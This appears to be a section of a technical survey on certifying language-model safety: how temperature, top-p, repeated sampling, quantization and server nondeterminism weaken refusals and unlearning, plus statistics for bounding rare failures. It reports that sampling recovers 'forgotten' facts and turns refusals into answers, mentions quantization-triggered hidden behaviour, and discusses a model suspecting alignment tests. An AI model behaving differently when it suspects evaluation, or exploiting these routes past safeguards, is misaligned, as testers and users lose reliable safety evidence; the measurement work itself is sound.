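Researchers have known since 2023 that changing generation settings can weaken a model's safety training. More recent experiments measure how much a test under one decoding rule can mislead about the model's behavior under another. Two of them concern unlearning, training a finished model to lose particular information while keeping its other abilities.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, examined a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They asked it questions about the books and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. The greedy answers suggested that the information was gone, but sampled answers still revealed some of it. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence bound on the probability of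 a leak was above 10%. The share of questions that actually leak that often may be smaller, because the bound also depends on the number of samples.

They also sampled 1,024 answers to a single question from TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies that a model first learns and then has to forget. Some pairs of unlearning methods had identical greedy scores but clearly different spreads of sampled scores. For two methods they tested on TOFU, the greedy score matched the average sampled score, so greedy testing missed only the spread. They tested safety training on three small chat models, using requests from a set of 100 harmful ones. In each model, the sampled answers to a request were on average more toxic than the greedy answer.

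In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured the expected leakage of the worst answer among k answers to the same question, so their score depends on the number of attempts. They drew 200 answers per question and, when leakage was scored yes or no, calculated the share of all possible groups of k answers from the 200 that contained at least one leak. This uses every sample, so it is more stable than drawing k answers once. The table gives their results on TOFU for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, at temperature 1 and without a top-p cutoff.

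| Model | 1 draw | 8 draws | 128 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| NPO (an unlearning method) | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO (a later variant) | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| Retrained without the facts | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| RULE-GradDiff (their own method) | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Leakage rises steeply with the number of draws, but more slowly than it would if every question had the same leak probability. If that probability were 0.206 per draw, 128 draws would almost certainly produce a leak, but the measured value for NPO is 0.745 because some questions leak often and others almost never do. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k applies to each prompt separately, so the average has to be taken afterwards. Putting the average failure rate into the formula overstates how many prompts eventually fail.

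The retrained model's results weaken the paper's conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to forget. That model was never trained on the facts, yet 128 draws gave a matching answer 62% of the time, presumably because some answers are easy to guess. BLUR-NPO scores lower than the retrained model at every number of draws, so this test gives no reason to think that it retains any of the facts. Repeated sampling does seem to bring out some remaining memory in NPO, whose excess over the retrained model grows from 0.037 at one draw to 0.123 at 128.

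Reisizadeh and colleagues also varied the decoding rule, and on TOFU the top-p threshold mattered more than the temperature. With a threshold of 0.2, leakage stayed nearly constant as the number of draws grew, even at temperature 1, whereas with no cutoff it rose even at temperature 0.2. This is probably because a top token with a probability of 0.2 or more reaches the 0.2 threshold by itself and is the only one kept, so decoding is close to greedy at most steps. In one example they traced token by token, sampling a single unlikely token at the start of the forgotten answer made the model far more confident about the rest of it, so a cutoff that removes that token removes nearly the whole leak.

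#### Refusals at high temperature

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how refusals change as the temperature rises. They ran seven open models on 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse. For each prompt a model refused under greedy decoding, they sampled ten answers at temperatures 1, 1.5 and 2. With Llama-3.1-8B on the largest of the three prompt sets, 98.5% of the sampled answers were refusals at temperature 1, 97.5% at 1.5 and 92.1% at 2. Across all models and prompt sets, the average refusal rate at temperature 2 was 91.9%. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal in ten attempts.

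These figures overstate the danger in some ways, because some of the refused prompts were harmless and the 8% of lost refusals includes garbled text. The results also depend on the cutoff used with each temperature. With Llama-3.1's default top-p of 0.9, almost every completion at temperature 2 was garbled, so Howard and colleagues used a different cutoff for this model. A high temperature without a suitable cutoff mostly produces nonsense, and the cutoffs that keep the text readable also make the answers that replace refusals usable.

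Their remedy is a new decoding rule. The model first decodes greedily, and the program compares the opening with a list of known refusal openings. If the text keeps matching, the user receives the greedy refusal. Once it stops matching, the program discards it and samples an answer at the chosen temperature. This decision depends only on the prompt, so every prompt that goes to sampling gets exactly the distribution it would have had without the rule. At temperature 2, the rule raised the average share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%, and the share of refused prompts that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten attempts fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%. Most of the remaining failures came from refusals that opened with wording outside the list.

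The gate would simplify verification on the prompts it catches, since the output distribution there shrinks to one greedy response that an oracle can check. Howard and colleagues describe their result as empirical and offer no formal guarantee. One condition they list is that the greedy probe is deterministic, which is often untrue on a real server.

### Temperature 0 on a shared server

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) can produce different texts for the same request, although in theory it always produces the same one. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-235B answered the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them placed Feynman's birth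 in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

The cause is a combination of rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions, and batching. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the programs on its chips split up the additions differently for small and large batches. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so the same request can get slightly different scores at different times. When two tokens are nearly tied, this may change which one greedy decoding picks, and the texts then diverge because the later tokens are chosen from different contexts.

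Thinking Machines rewrote these programs so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fastest deterministic version took 42 seconds for 1,000 short sequences, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software.

For a certificate, "temperature 0" is therefore a decoding rule with a small and uncontrolled amount of randomness, unless the server runs software of this kind. In the Feynman example, a single greedy test would have followed the minority branch less than 1% of the time, so if that branch had contained the violation, most testers would have missed it.

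Sampling at an ordinary temperature is less fragile, because small changes in the scores make only small changes in the probabilities. Suppose the served scores differ from the verified ones by at most ε for every token and every context. The numerator and the denominator of the softmax can then each change by a factor of at most exp(ε/τ), so a response of N tokens changes in probability by a factor of at most exp(2εN/τ). Adding up the bad responses gives

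> P_served(bad) ≤ exp(2εN/τ) · P_verified(bad)

For 32 tokens at temperature 1 and ε = 0.001, the factor is 1.07, so a verified bound of 3% becomes 3.2%. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 600, and the bound is too loose to be useful unless the verified probability was tiny. The factor grows without limit as the temperature approaches 0, which is consistent with greedy decoding, where a tiny change in the scores can change the chosen token. The bound doesn't hold under top-k or top-p sampling, because a small change in the scores can move a token from just below the cutoff to above it, and its probability then jumps from zero to a positive value.

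Quantization usually shifts the scores much more than a different order of addition does. To save memory and time, deployers often store each weight in fewer bits than the model used in training, for example 4 instead of 16, which rounds every weight. The quantized network is strictly speaking a different function, so a certificate for the original weights does not reliably apply to it. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behavior, showing that someone could exploit this difference.

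The remedy is fairly simple for the tree methods because they need only next-token probabilities, regardless of how the model stores its weights. A deployer can run the verifier on the quantized model, inside the software that will serve it. Results will still vary somewhat between runs, as they did with BEAVER, so a prompt whose bound is very close to the threshold needs a margin.

### Fixing, covering or enforcing the settings

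The simplest policy is to write the settings into the certificate, such as temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, a named quantized version and a stated number of attempts. This requires no extra work and gives the tightest bound, but it is also the easiest to break, since the certificate lapses when somebody changes one of these values.

A verifier could instead prove a bound that holds over a range of temperatures. This needs no further forward passes on the explored tree, because the temperature is applied to the scores after the network has produced them. As the temperature rises, a token's probability increases while its score is below the average score, weighted by the current probabilities, and decreases once its score is above that average. The average only falls, so each token's probability rises to at most one peak and then declines, and its lowest value over a range is at one of the two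 ends. Multiplying these lowest values along each accepted response, then adding up the results, gives a lower bound on the probability of a safe answer at every temperature in the range. For top-p at a fixed temperature, the probabilities in a finite tree change only at finitely many thresholds, so a program can check them all.

Such a bound can become loose very quickly. An acceptable response of 32 tokens, each with probability 0.99 at temperature 1, has an overall probability of 0.72. At temperature 1.5, this falls to 0.23 if the remaining 1% at each step belongs to a single alternative token, and to 0.002 if it is spread evenly over 100 tokens. To certify safety up to temperature 1.5, a verifier would then have to find the missing probability among an enormous number of other responses. Certifying a narrow range, such as 0.6 to 0.8, seems feasible where certifying 0.8 alone already is,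 but covering every setting a user might choose probably isn't.

The remaining policy is to have the server reject requests whose settings fall outside the certified values. This keeps the bound tight and makes the certificate's assumption true, but only someone who controls the server can do it.

### Who controls the settings

Several companies that host models no longer let users change these settings, at least for some models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and certain values return an error. Moonshot's documentation for its Kimi models lists the temperature, the top-p value of 0.95 and the limit of one answer per request as unchangeable for Kimi K2.6, whereas older Kimi models have adjustable defaults. OpenAI's practice varies by model, and its *Create chat completion* page warns that newer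 reasoning models in particular may not support every parameter. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message that limited the model to the default temperature of 1. A table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists reasoning models as generally accepting no sampling settings, though GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p with its reasoning switched off.

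Fixed settings help with verification. A tester who samples through an interface with fixed settings automatically tests the right pair of model and settings, together with the provider's quantization and batching, as long as the provider doesn't change them afterwards. But software that accepts a setting and then ignores it can mislead the tester. According to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for that model. A tester who asked for temperature 0 there could mistake ordinary samples for greedy answers.

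Hosted models without a temperature control can still have settings that affect the distribution of answers. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has five effort levels, which determine how deeply the model thinks before it answers. The default is high for Fable 5.2 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so a request that omits the effort level runs at a different level on each model. A certificate for a hosted reasoning model should therefore also state the effort level.

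Hosts have much less control over the number of attempts. Kimi's limit of one answer per request doesn't stop anyone from sending the same request again, and per-account limits do little against a person with many accounts. A host can make a thousand attempts slow or expensive, but it is safer to require a failure probability per draw so low that the chance of any failure stays tolerable over as many draws as an attacker can make.

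Nobody can enforce the certified settings on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The developer can recommend a temperature and ship defaults, as the makers of the models that Howard and colleagues tested do, but whoever runs the model chooses the decoding rule, the quantization and the number of attempts. A certificate still helps a deployer who keeps to the certified settings. It does not protect against a user who wants the bad answer, because that user can raise the temperature, sample thousands of times on their own machine and keep the one response that works.

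## How many samples are needed to certify a rare failure rate

Anyone who can send requests to a model can sample its answers and count the failures. Sampling needs no access to token probabilities, works for answers of any length and tests the model under whatever settings the host has fixed. But a finite sample supports only a confidence bound on the failure rate, and the number of samples needed grows in inverse proportion to the rate the tester wants to rule out.

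### The bound from a clean test

Suppose the true failure rate is p and a tester draws n independent answers. Each answer is acceptable with probability 1 − p, so the whole test is clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean test becomes. After a clean test, the tester picks a small error probability α and rules out every rate at which such a test would have had a probability below α. The largest remaining rate solves (1 − p)^n = α, so the upper bound is

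> 1 − α^(1/n)

For 100 clean answers and α = 0.05, the bound is 2.95%. When n is large, the bound is very close to ln(1/α)/n. Since ln 20 is about 2.996, the bound at 95% confidence is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 99% confidence it is about 4.6/n.

The 95% describes the testing procedure. It is not the probability that the tested system's rate is below the bound, which also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

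### When some answers fail

If k of the n answers fail, the tester can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which applies the same reasoning in both directions. Its upper end U is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability α/2, and its lower end L is the rate at which k or more failures would have probability α/2:

> Σ C(n,i) · U^i · (1 − U)^(n−i) = α/2, summed over i from 0 to k
>
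> Σ C(n,i) · L^i · (1 − L)^(n−i) = α/2, summed over i from k to n

Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of n. The interval contains the true rate with probability at least 1 − α, whatever that rate is. For 3 failures in 100 answers, the 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%.

With no failures, L is 0 and U is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), or about 3.7/n at 95% confidence. Nazeri and colleagues use this two-sided version. Its upper limit is looser than 3/n because half of the allowed error goes to the lower limit, which is unnecessary for a safety claim. A tester who wants only an upper limit can use all of α in the first equation. Then certifying a rate of 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence takes 3.0 million answers if none fail, 4.7 million if one fails and 10.5 million if five fail.

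The tester should fix the sample size n in advance. A tester who watches the bounds and stops sampling when they look favorable will report wrong bounds with probability greater than α. Nazeri and colleagues plotted the interval for one prompt as the sample grew. At temperature 1, four answers were harmful, and the bounds jumped instead of narrowing steadily.

### From test size to deployment size

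The table gives the 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate after tests of different sizes with no failures, and the number of failures to expect in a billion uses if the true rate equals that bound.

| Clean answers | Upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 3 million | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
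| 300 billion | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.01 |

The true number of failures may be much smaller than the number in the last column, but the test can't rule that number out. A test that draws a thousand answers a second would certify a rate of one in a million in 50 minutes, but that rate allows a thousand failures in a billion uses. To keep the chance of even one failure in a billion uses below 1%, the rate has to be about 10⁻¹¹, which the same test would take nine and a half years to certify.

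More generally, if a deployer accepts a probability δ of any failure in N uses, the failure rate must be at most about δ/N, and certifying that takes about 3N/δ test answers with no failures. With δ = 1%, the test has to be 300 times as large as the deployment. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its September 2026 DevDay recap. If each sent one request a week, a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ would produce an average of 1,200 failures a week, and certifying a 1% chance of any failure in a week would take 360 billion answers with no failures.

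*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. How much this gap matters depends on the harm. A company may be able to tolerate a thousand rude replies in a billion, but not a thousand usable recipes for a nerve agent. Extrapolation and importance sampling can estimate rates far below 3/n, but they need further assumptions about the failures.

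### The classical infeasibility argument

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft and nuclear reactors decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, a number based on the scale of deployment. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life.

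In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for such rates. They modelled software that receives K inputs per unit of time and fails on each with a constant probability p, so that it fails within time t with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). Software with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

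Debugging doesn't shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure rate had fallen with each bug removed. The programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would have taken 340,000 years of testing to appear.

They conceded that testers can measure a slow system's failure rate if they can run it much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes only 16 days. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't be sped up in this way. A popular language model handles far more inputs than a flight controller, but testers can run many copies of it at once in a data center. For them, the number of answers needed is a bigger difficulty than the length of the test.

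Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the argument to self-driving cars. Their formula for the number of failure-free miles needed, n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), is the zero-failure bound solved for n. Here C is the confidence level and R is the probability of driving a mile without a failure. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers. That would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about 12.5 years. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

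Measuring the rate takes much longer than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that testers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%. Crashes and injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without a failure could be enough to meet acceptable standards for them. A safer benchmark requires a longer test. *Automated Driving System Safety* (Young, 2020) gives a requirement of 1.9 billion miles for Sweden, where ordinary cars have very few fatal crashes, but only millions of miles for China and the United States.

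Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from a probability distribution over possible failure rates and updates it on the test results. For an observer who starts with almost no information, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failure has a 50:50 chance of running for another t₀. The equivalent for a language model starts from the assumption that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n clean answers, the probability that the next m are also clean is then

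> (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

If testers start with no information about the failure rate, then after 3 million clean answers the chance that the next billion uses are all clean is 0.3%. Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is unrealistic, since developers usually know something about their system before they test it.

### What prior evidence can add

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only a car's miles and failures. One of the researchers who later reworked it calls this unrealistic in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first. The question is then how much driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify.

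Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, turned this into a method. Bayesian inference normally requires a complete prior distribution, whose details largely determine the result when a test finds few or no failures. They ask the assessor for much less, mainly a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most an ambitious engineering goal ε. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favorable result.

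For a clean test, we can work out this worst case directly. The assessor wants to claim that the rate is at most p, where p is above ε. The least favorable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where a bad system is hardest to detect. The confidence after n clean answers is then

> θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The table shows how many clean answers would bring this to 95% for a claim of p = 10⁻⁶ and a goal of ε = 10⁻⁷.

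| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁷ | Clean answers needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |
| 95% | None |

The classical test needs 3.0 million, so prior evidence reduces the testing needed only for an assessor who was already fairly confident. Even 90% prior confidence reduces it by less than a factor of four. This comparison is loose because, as Zhao and colleagues stress, confidence means different things in the two methods. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern earlier. In one of their examples, an observer concludes from 1,000 failure-free hours that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but only because the observer already put that chance at 46%.

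A prior of 90% needs justification. For cars, Zhao and colleagues point to simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the vehicle, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. A language model has no such component, although the program around it may have one, such as a rule that blocks every outgoing payment. Success with earlier models is also evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all n earlier products of a development method met their target, an observer with no other information should expect the next to meet it with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. They assume that the new product resembles the old ones, but know of no way to measure that resemblance for software.

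Builders can also try to reach a very low failure rate by combining components with higher ones. If a model gives a bad answer once in a million times and a filter misses one bad answer in a million, the combined rate would be 10⁻¹², as long as the filter's misses are unrelated to the kind of answer. Butler and Finelli examined this idea for systems in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the programs vote on the output. In an experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 such programs on a million inputs, and the programs failed together much more often than independence would predict. At very low rates, testing can't show whether failures are independent. If each program fails once in 10⁵ hours, independence implies about one joint failure in 10¹⁰ hours. If the true joint rate were one in 10⁷ hours, a test lasting a hundred years would probably still find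 no joint failures.

Computing has become much cheaper since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that very large simulated tests had become feasible. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that larger tests make other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment and the oracle are trustworthy. However large the sample, the zero-failure bound still assumes that the draws are independent, the system stays the same, the test resembles deployment and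 the oracle is reliable.

### Independent draws

The bound applies directly to a claim about one prompt, because repeated answers generated with fresh random numbers are independent. For a claim about a whole distribution of prompts, repeated answers to the same prompt carry less information than answers to different prompts, because a prompt that produces one failure is likely to produce more.

Suppose a tester draws m answers to each of many prompts, n answers in total. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two answers to the same prompt. It is 0 if every prompt fails equally often and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does. The average failure rate is then only as precise as it would be with

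> n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers. For 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and ρ = 0.1, the million answers are worth about 9,900.

A test with no failures can be even more misleading. If one prompt in 500 always fails and the rest never do, a random set of 1,000 prompts misses all the bad ones with probability 13.5%. All million answers are then clean, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in a million, while the true rate is 2 in 1,000. A bound that holds however the failures are spread across prompts has to be based on the number of prompts, and for 1,000 clean prompts it is 3 in 1,000.

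The remedy is to draw one answer to each of a million prompts. If the prompts are independent of one another, the draws are too, and the bound applies to the average failure rate over the distribution of prompts. A million prompts generated by a program from 50 templates may provide little more information than 50 independent prompts if failures depend on the template. When Wadhwa and colleagues generalized to a distribution in BEAVER, they avoided the problem of repeated answers by counting each prompt as a single observation.

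Consecutive tests can also depend on each other, for instance when an agent keeps files or memory between tasks. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the conservative Bayesian method to this case. They add a second unknown, the probability that a run fails when the previous run failed. The assessor also has to state a prior confidence about the direction of the dependence.

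### A fixed system

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a test supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested. For a hosted model, the version includes the weights, settings, system prompt and any filters, and strictly speaking, changing any of them restarts the sample count.

The rule is particularly awkward after a failed test, because the developer will want to fix the problem and then can't count the earlier clean answers as evidence about the new version. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be running the system for a long time without a failure. They were writing about edits to ordinary programs. Further training usually changes many of a language model's weights at once, which makes it even harder to argue that the rest of its behavior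 has stayed the same.

Repeated testing also raises the chance of certifying a model that should fail. Suppose a developer tests successive versions, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit. Each version passes a 95% confidence test with probability 5%. After 14 versions, the chance that at least one has passed is 51%, and if the developer releases that one, its certificate will look the same as one from a first attempt. The developer should state how many versions it tested and divide α (here 5%) by that number.

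Zhao and colleagues offer a partial way round the rule. If an assessor states a belief about how the failure rates before and after a change are related, some of the old evidence carries over. They also suggest that a car's failure rate might stay roughly constant while its learned components change, if a simple safety subsystem catches most of the errors those components make. The assessor's belief and the assumption about the subsystem both need supporting evidence.

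### A test that resembles deployment

The bound applies to the distribution the tester sampled from. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another. Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They mention that developers can partly correct a mismatch with beta-test data, though not when use changes over time.

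The assumption that test queries are drawn from the deployment distribution is very strict at low rates. Suppose a share η of deployment queries is of a kind the test never includes. The test gives no information about these queries, so in the worst case they all fail and the deployment failure rate is about η higher than the bound. To certify a rate of 10⁻⁶, the tester would need to know that fewer than one query in a million is of an untested kind, which is hardly possible for a public chatbot. Attackers make this worse because they look for the prompts that fail most often.

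#### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes the test. The UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This doesn't show that the model behaved better for that reason. But the sampling argument assumes that being tested doesn't change the failure rate, and a tester who sees only the test answers can't check this.

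A simple model shows how much could be at stake. Let a be the failure rate when the model considers that it might be in a test, and b the rate when it does not. If the 96% figure applied to the tester's prompts, the test would measure

> 0.96a + 0.04b

If n test answers contain no failures, the upper bound on this mixture is 3/n. The second term can't exceed that, so b is at most 75/n. For 3 million answers without a failure, the bound on b is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, 25 times weaker than the nominal 10⁻⁶. If the model never thought of tests in ordinary use, a billion uses could contain 25,000 failures instead of 1,000. If it had thought of tests while producing every test answer, the test would give no bound on b.

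The calculation treats the model's suspicion as a yes or no, and assumes that the remaining 4% of cases otherwise resemble real use. The 96% matters less than how far it differs from the rate in deployment. A model that suspected a test equally often in both settings would cause no bias of this kind, so testers need to measure the rate in deployment too. They could also replay real requests to make the test harder to recognize. This is easier for single answers than for agents, because agent tests usually rely on simulated websites and accounts.

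### An oracle better than the target rate

At very low target failure rates, even rare oracle errors can decide the result. Suppose the oracle wrongly rejects one good answer in a thousand. A sample of 3 million answers then produces about 3,000 false alarms, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10⁻³ even if the model never fails. That is a thousand times a target of 10⁻⁶. People can repair this by reading the 3,000 rejected answers and correcting the labels.

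Bad answers that the oracle accepts are much harder to deal with, because they are mixed in with almost 3 million accepted answers. If one answer in 10,000 is bad in a way that the oracle never detects, the true failure rate is at least 10⁻⁴, but a test of any size can still report no failures. To show directly that such answers make up less than 10⁻⁶ of the output, a more reliable judge would have to check about 3 million accepted answers, as many as in the original test. At a minute per answer, that would take one person 25 years of full-time work.

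An easier method is available if the tester knows how often the oracle overlooks a bad answer. If it misses a share f of them, independently of everything else, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(n(1 − f)). With f = 20%, the tester needs 3.75 million clean answers instead of 3 million, a modest increase. But the tester has to measure f on known bad answers that resemble the ones the model would give in use. If the model fails in a way that the known examples don't include, the oracle may miss all such failures, and the measured f would not reflect this.

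The software that runs the test can cause similar errors. If it discards answers that time out, and bad answers tend to be long, it removes failures before the oracle checks them. Drawing more samples won't correct this error.

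## Estimating failure rates too small to observe

A test of n answers with no failures rules out failure rates above about 3/n, but not lower ones. Several methods estimate these lower rates by using more information than whether each sample failed, such as how probable a failure was or how a half-finished answer was developing. Each method relies on an assumption that its own samples can't fully check, so it gives an estimate rather than a bound.

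### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. Two queries that both pass a test may have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a trillion, and a pass-or-fail record doesn't distinguish them. The probabilities show how close the worst queries came to failing and how quickly the highest probability rises as more queries are tested.

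Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Q(1,000) is roughly the worst value to expect among 1,000 queries, and the aim is to predict Q(n) for an n much larger than the test. The method converts each probability p into a score:

> ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, and every score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so extrapolation can't produce an impossible value. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, says that under fairly general conditions the largest of many random values follow one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel shape, for which the upper tail is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

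> log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one query in n should exceed, −(log n + b)/a, and converting that score back gives Q(n).

Each tenfold increase in queries shrinks −log p by the same factor. Suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3, so the forecast exponent is 2.67 for 10,000 queries, 1.78 for 100,000 and 1.19 for a million, or probabilities of 0.2%, 1.7% and 6.5%. In this example, the worst query in a test of 1,000 fails once in 10,000 answers, and the worst of a million is forecast to fail about once in 15.

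#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers fitted the line to 100 to 1,000 queries and predicted the results for larger sets. Most experiments defined the unwanted behavior as producing one exact sentence, because a single forward pass gives its probability. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, using their mean and spread. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

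| | Gumbel-tail forecast | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts of the worst query that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Average error, chance of any failure (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50, yet 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method is therefore usually serviceable but occasionally very wrong, and one cannot tell from the forecast alone which case applies. When it is wrong, it tends to overestimate the risk, which is the safer direction.

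The results were better in a smaller experiment closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that indicated failure. The forecasts for the worst query had an average error of 0.17, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether that query would fail more than half the time.

The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion extends the line across six powers of ten, twice as far as in any of the experiments, and the line is still fitted to ten points. That is a larger step than Jones and colleagues suggest when they argue that reaching billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot.

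#### A few queries can carry most of the risk

The worst query matters because of how risks add up. If users send n queries and get one answer to each, the chance of at least one failure is

> 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. Suppose 99,990 of 100,000 queries have a probability of 10⁻⁸ and ten have a probability of 5%. The 99,990 ordinary queries together produce a failure with probability 0.1%, while the ten bad ones do so with probability 40%. A test of 1,000 random queries would miss all ten bad ones about 90% of the time, and a tester who then used only the observed probabilities would put the risk at 0.1%. This is why Jones and colleagues, when they simulate a deployment, take the probabilities of ordinary queries from the test and those of the most extreme queries from the fitted line.

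Risk can also be spread across many queries. If each of the 100,000 queries had a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%, and no single query would stand out. Jones and colleagues found that the aggregate risk could be high even when no individual query had a high elicitation probability.

### Sampling from a worse model and correcting for it

The forecast depends on elicitation probabilities that may be far too small to measure by sampling answers from the real model. Importance sampling estimates them by sampling from a different model, the proposal, which fails often. It weights each failure by the probability of that answer under the real model divided by its probability under the proposal.

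Suppose a model can give two harmful answers to a query, A with probability 6 × 10⁻⁵ and B with probability 4 × 10⁻⁵, so the true rate is 10⁻⁴. The proposal gives A with probability 0.2, B with probability 0.4 and a harmless answer otherwise. The weight of A is 6 × 10⁻⁵ / 0.2 = 3 × 10⁻⁴, and the weight of B is 10⁻⁴. A thousand draws from the proposal contain about 200 As and 400 Bs, and the estimate is

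> (200 × 3 × 10⁻⁴ + 400 × 10⁻⁴) / 1,000 = 10⁻⁴

A thousand draws from the real model would contain no harmful answer at all about 90% of the time.

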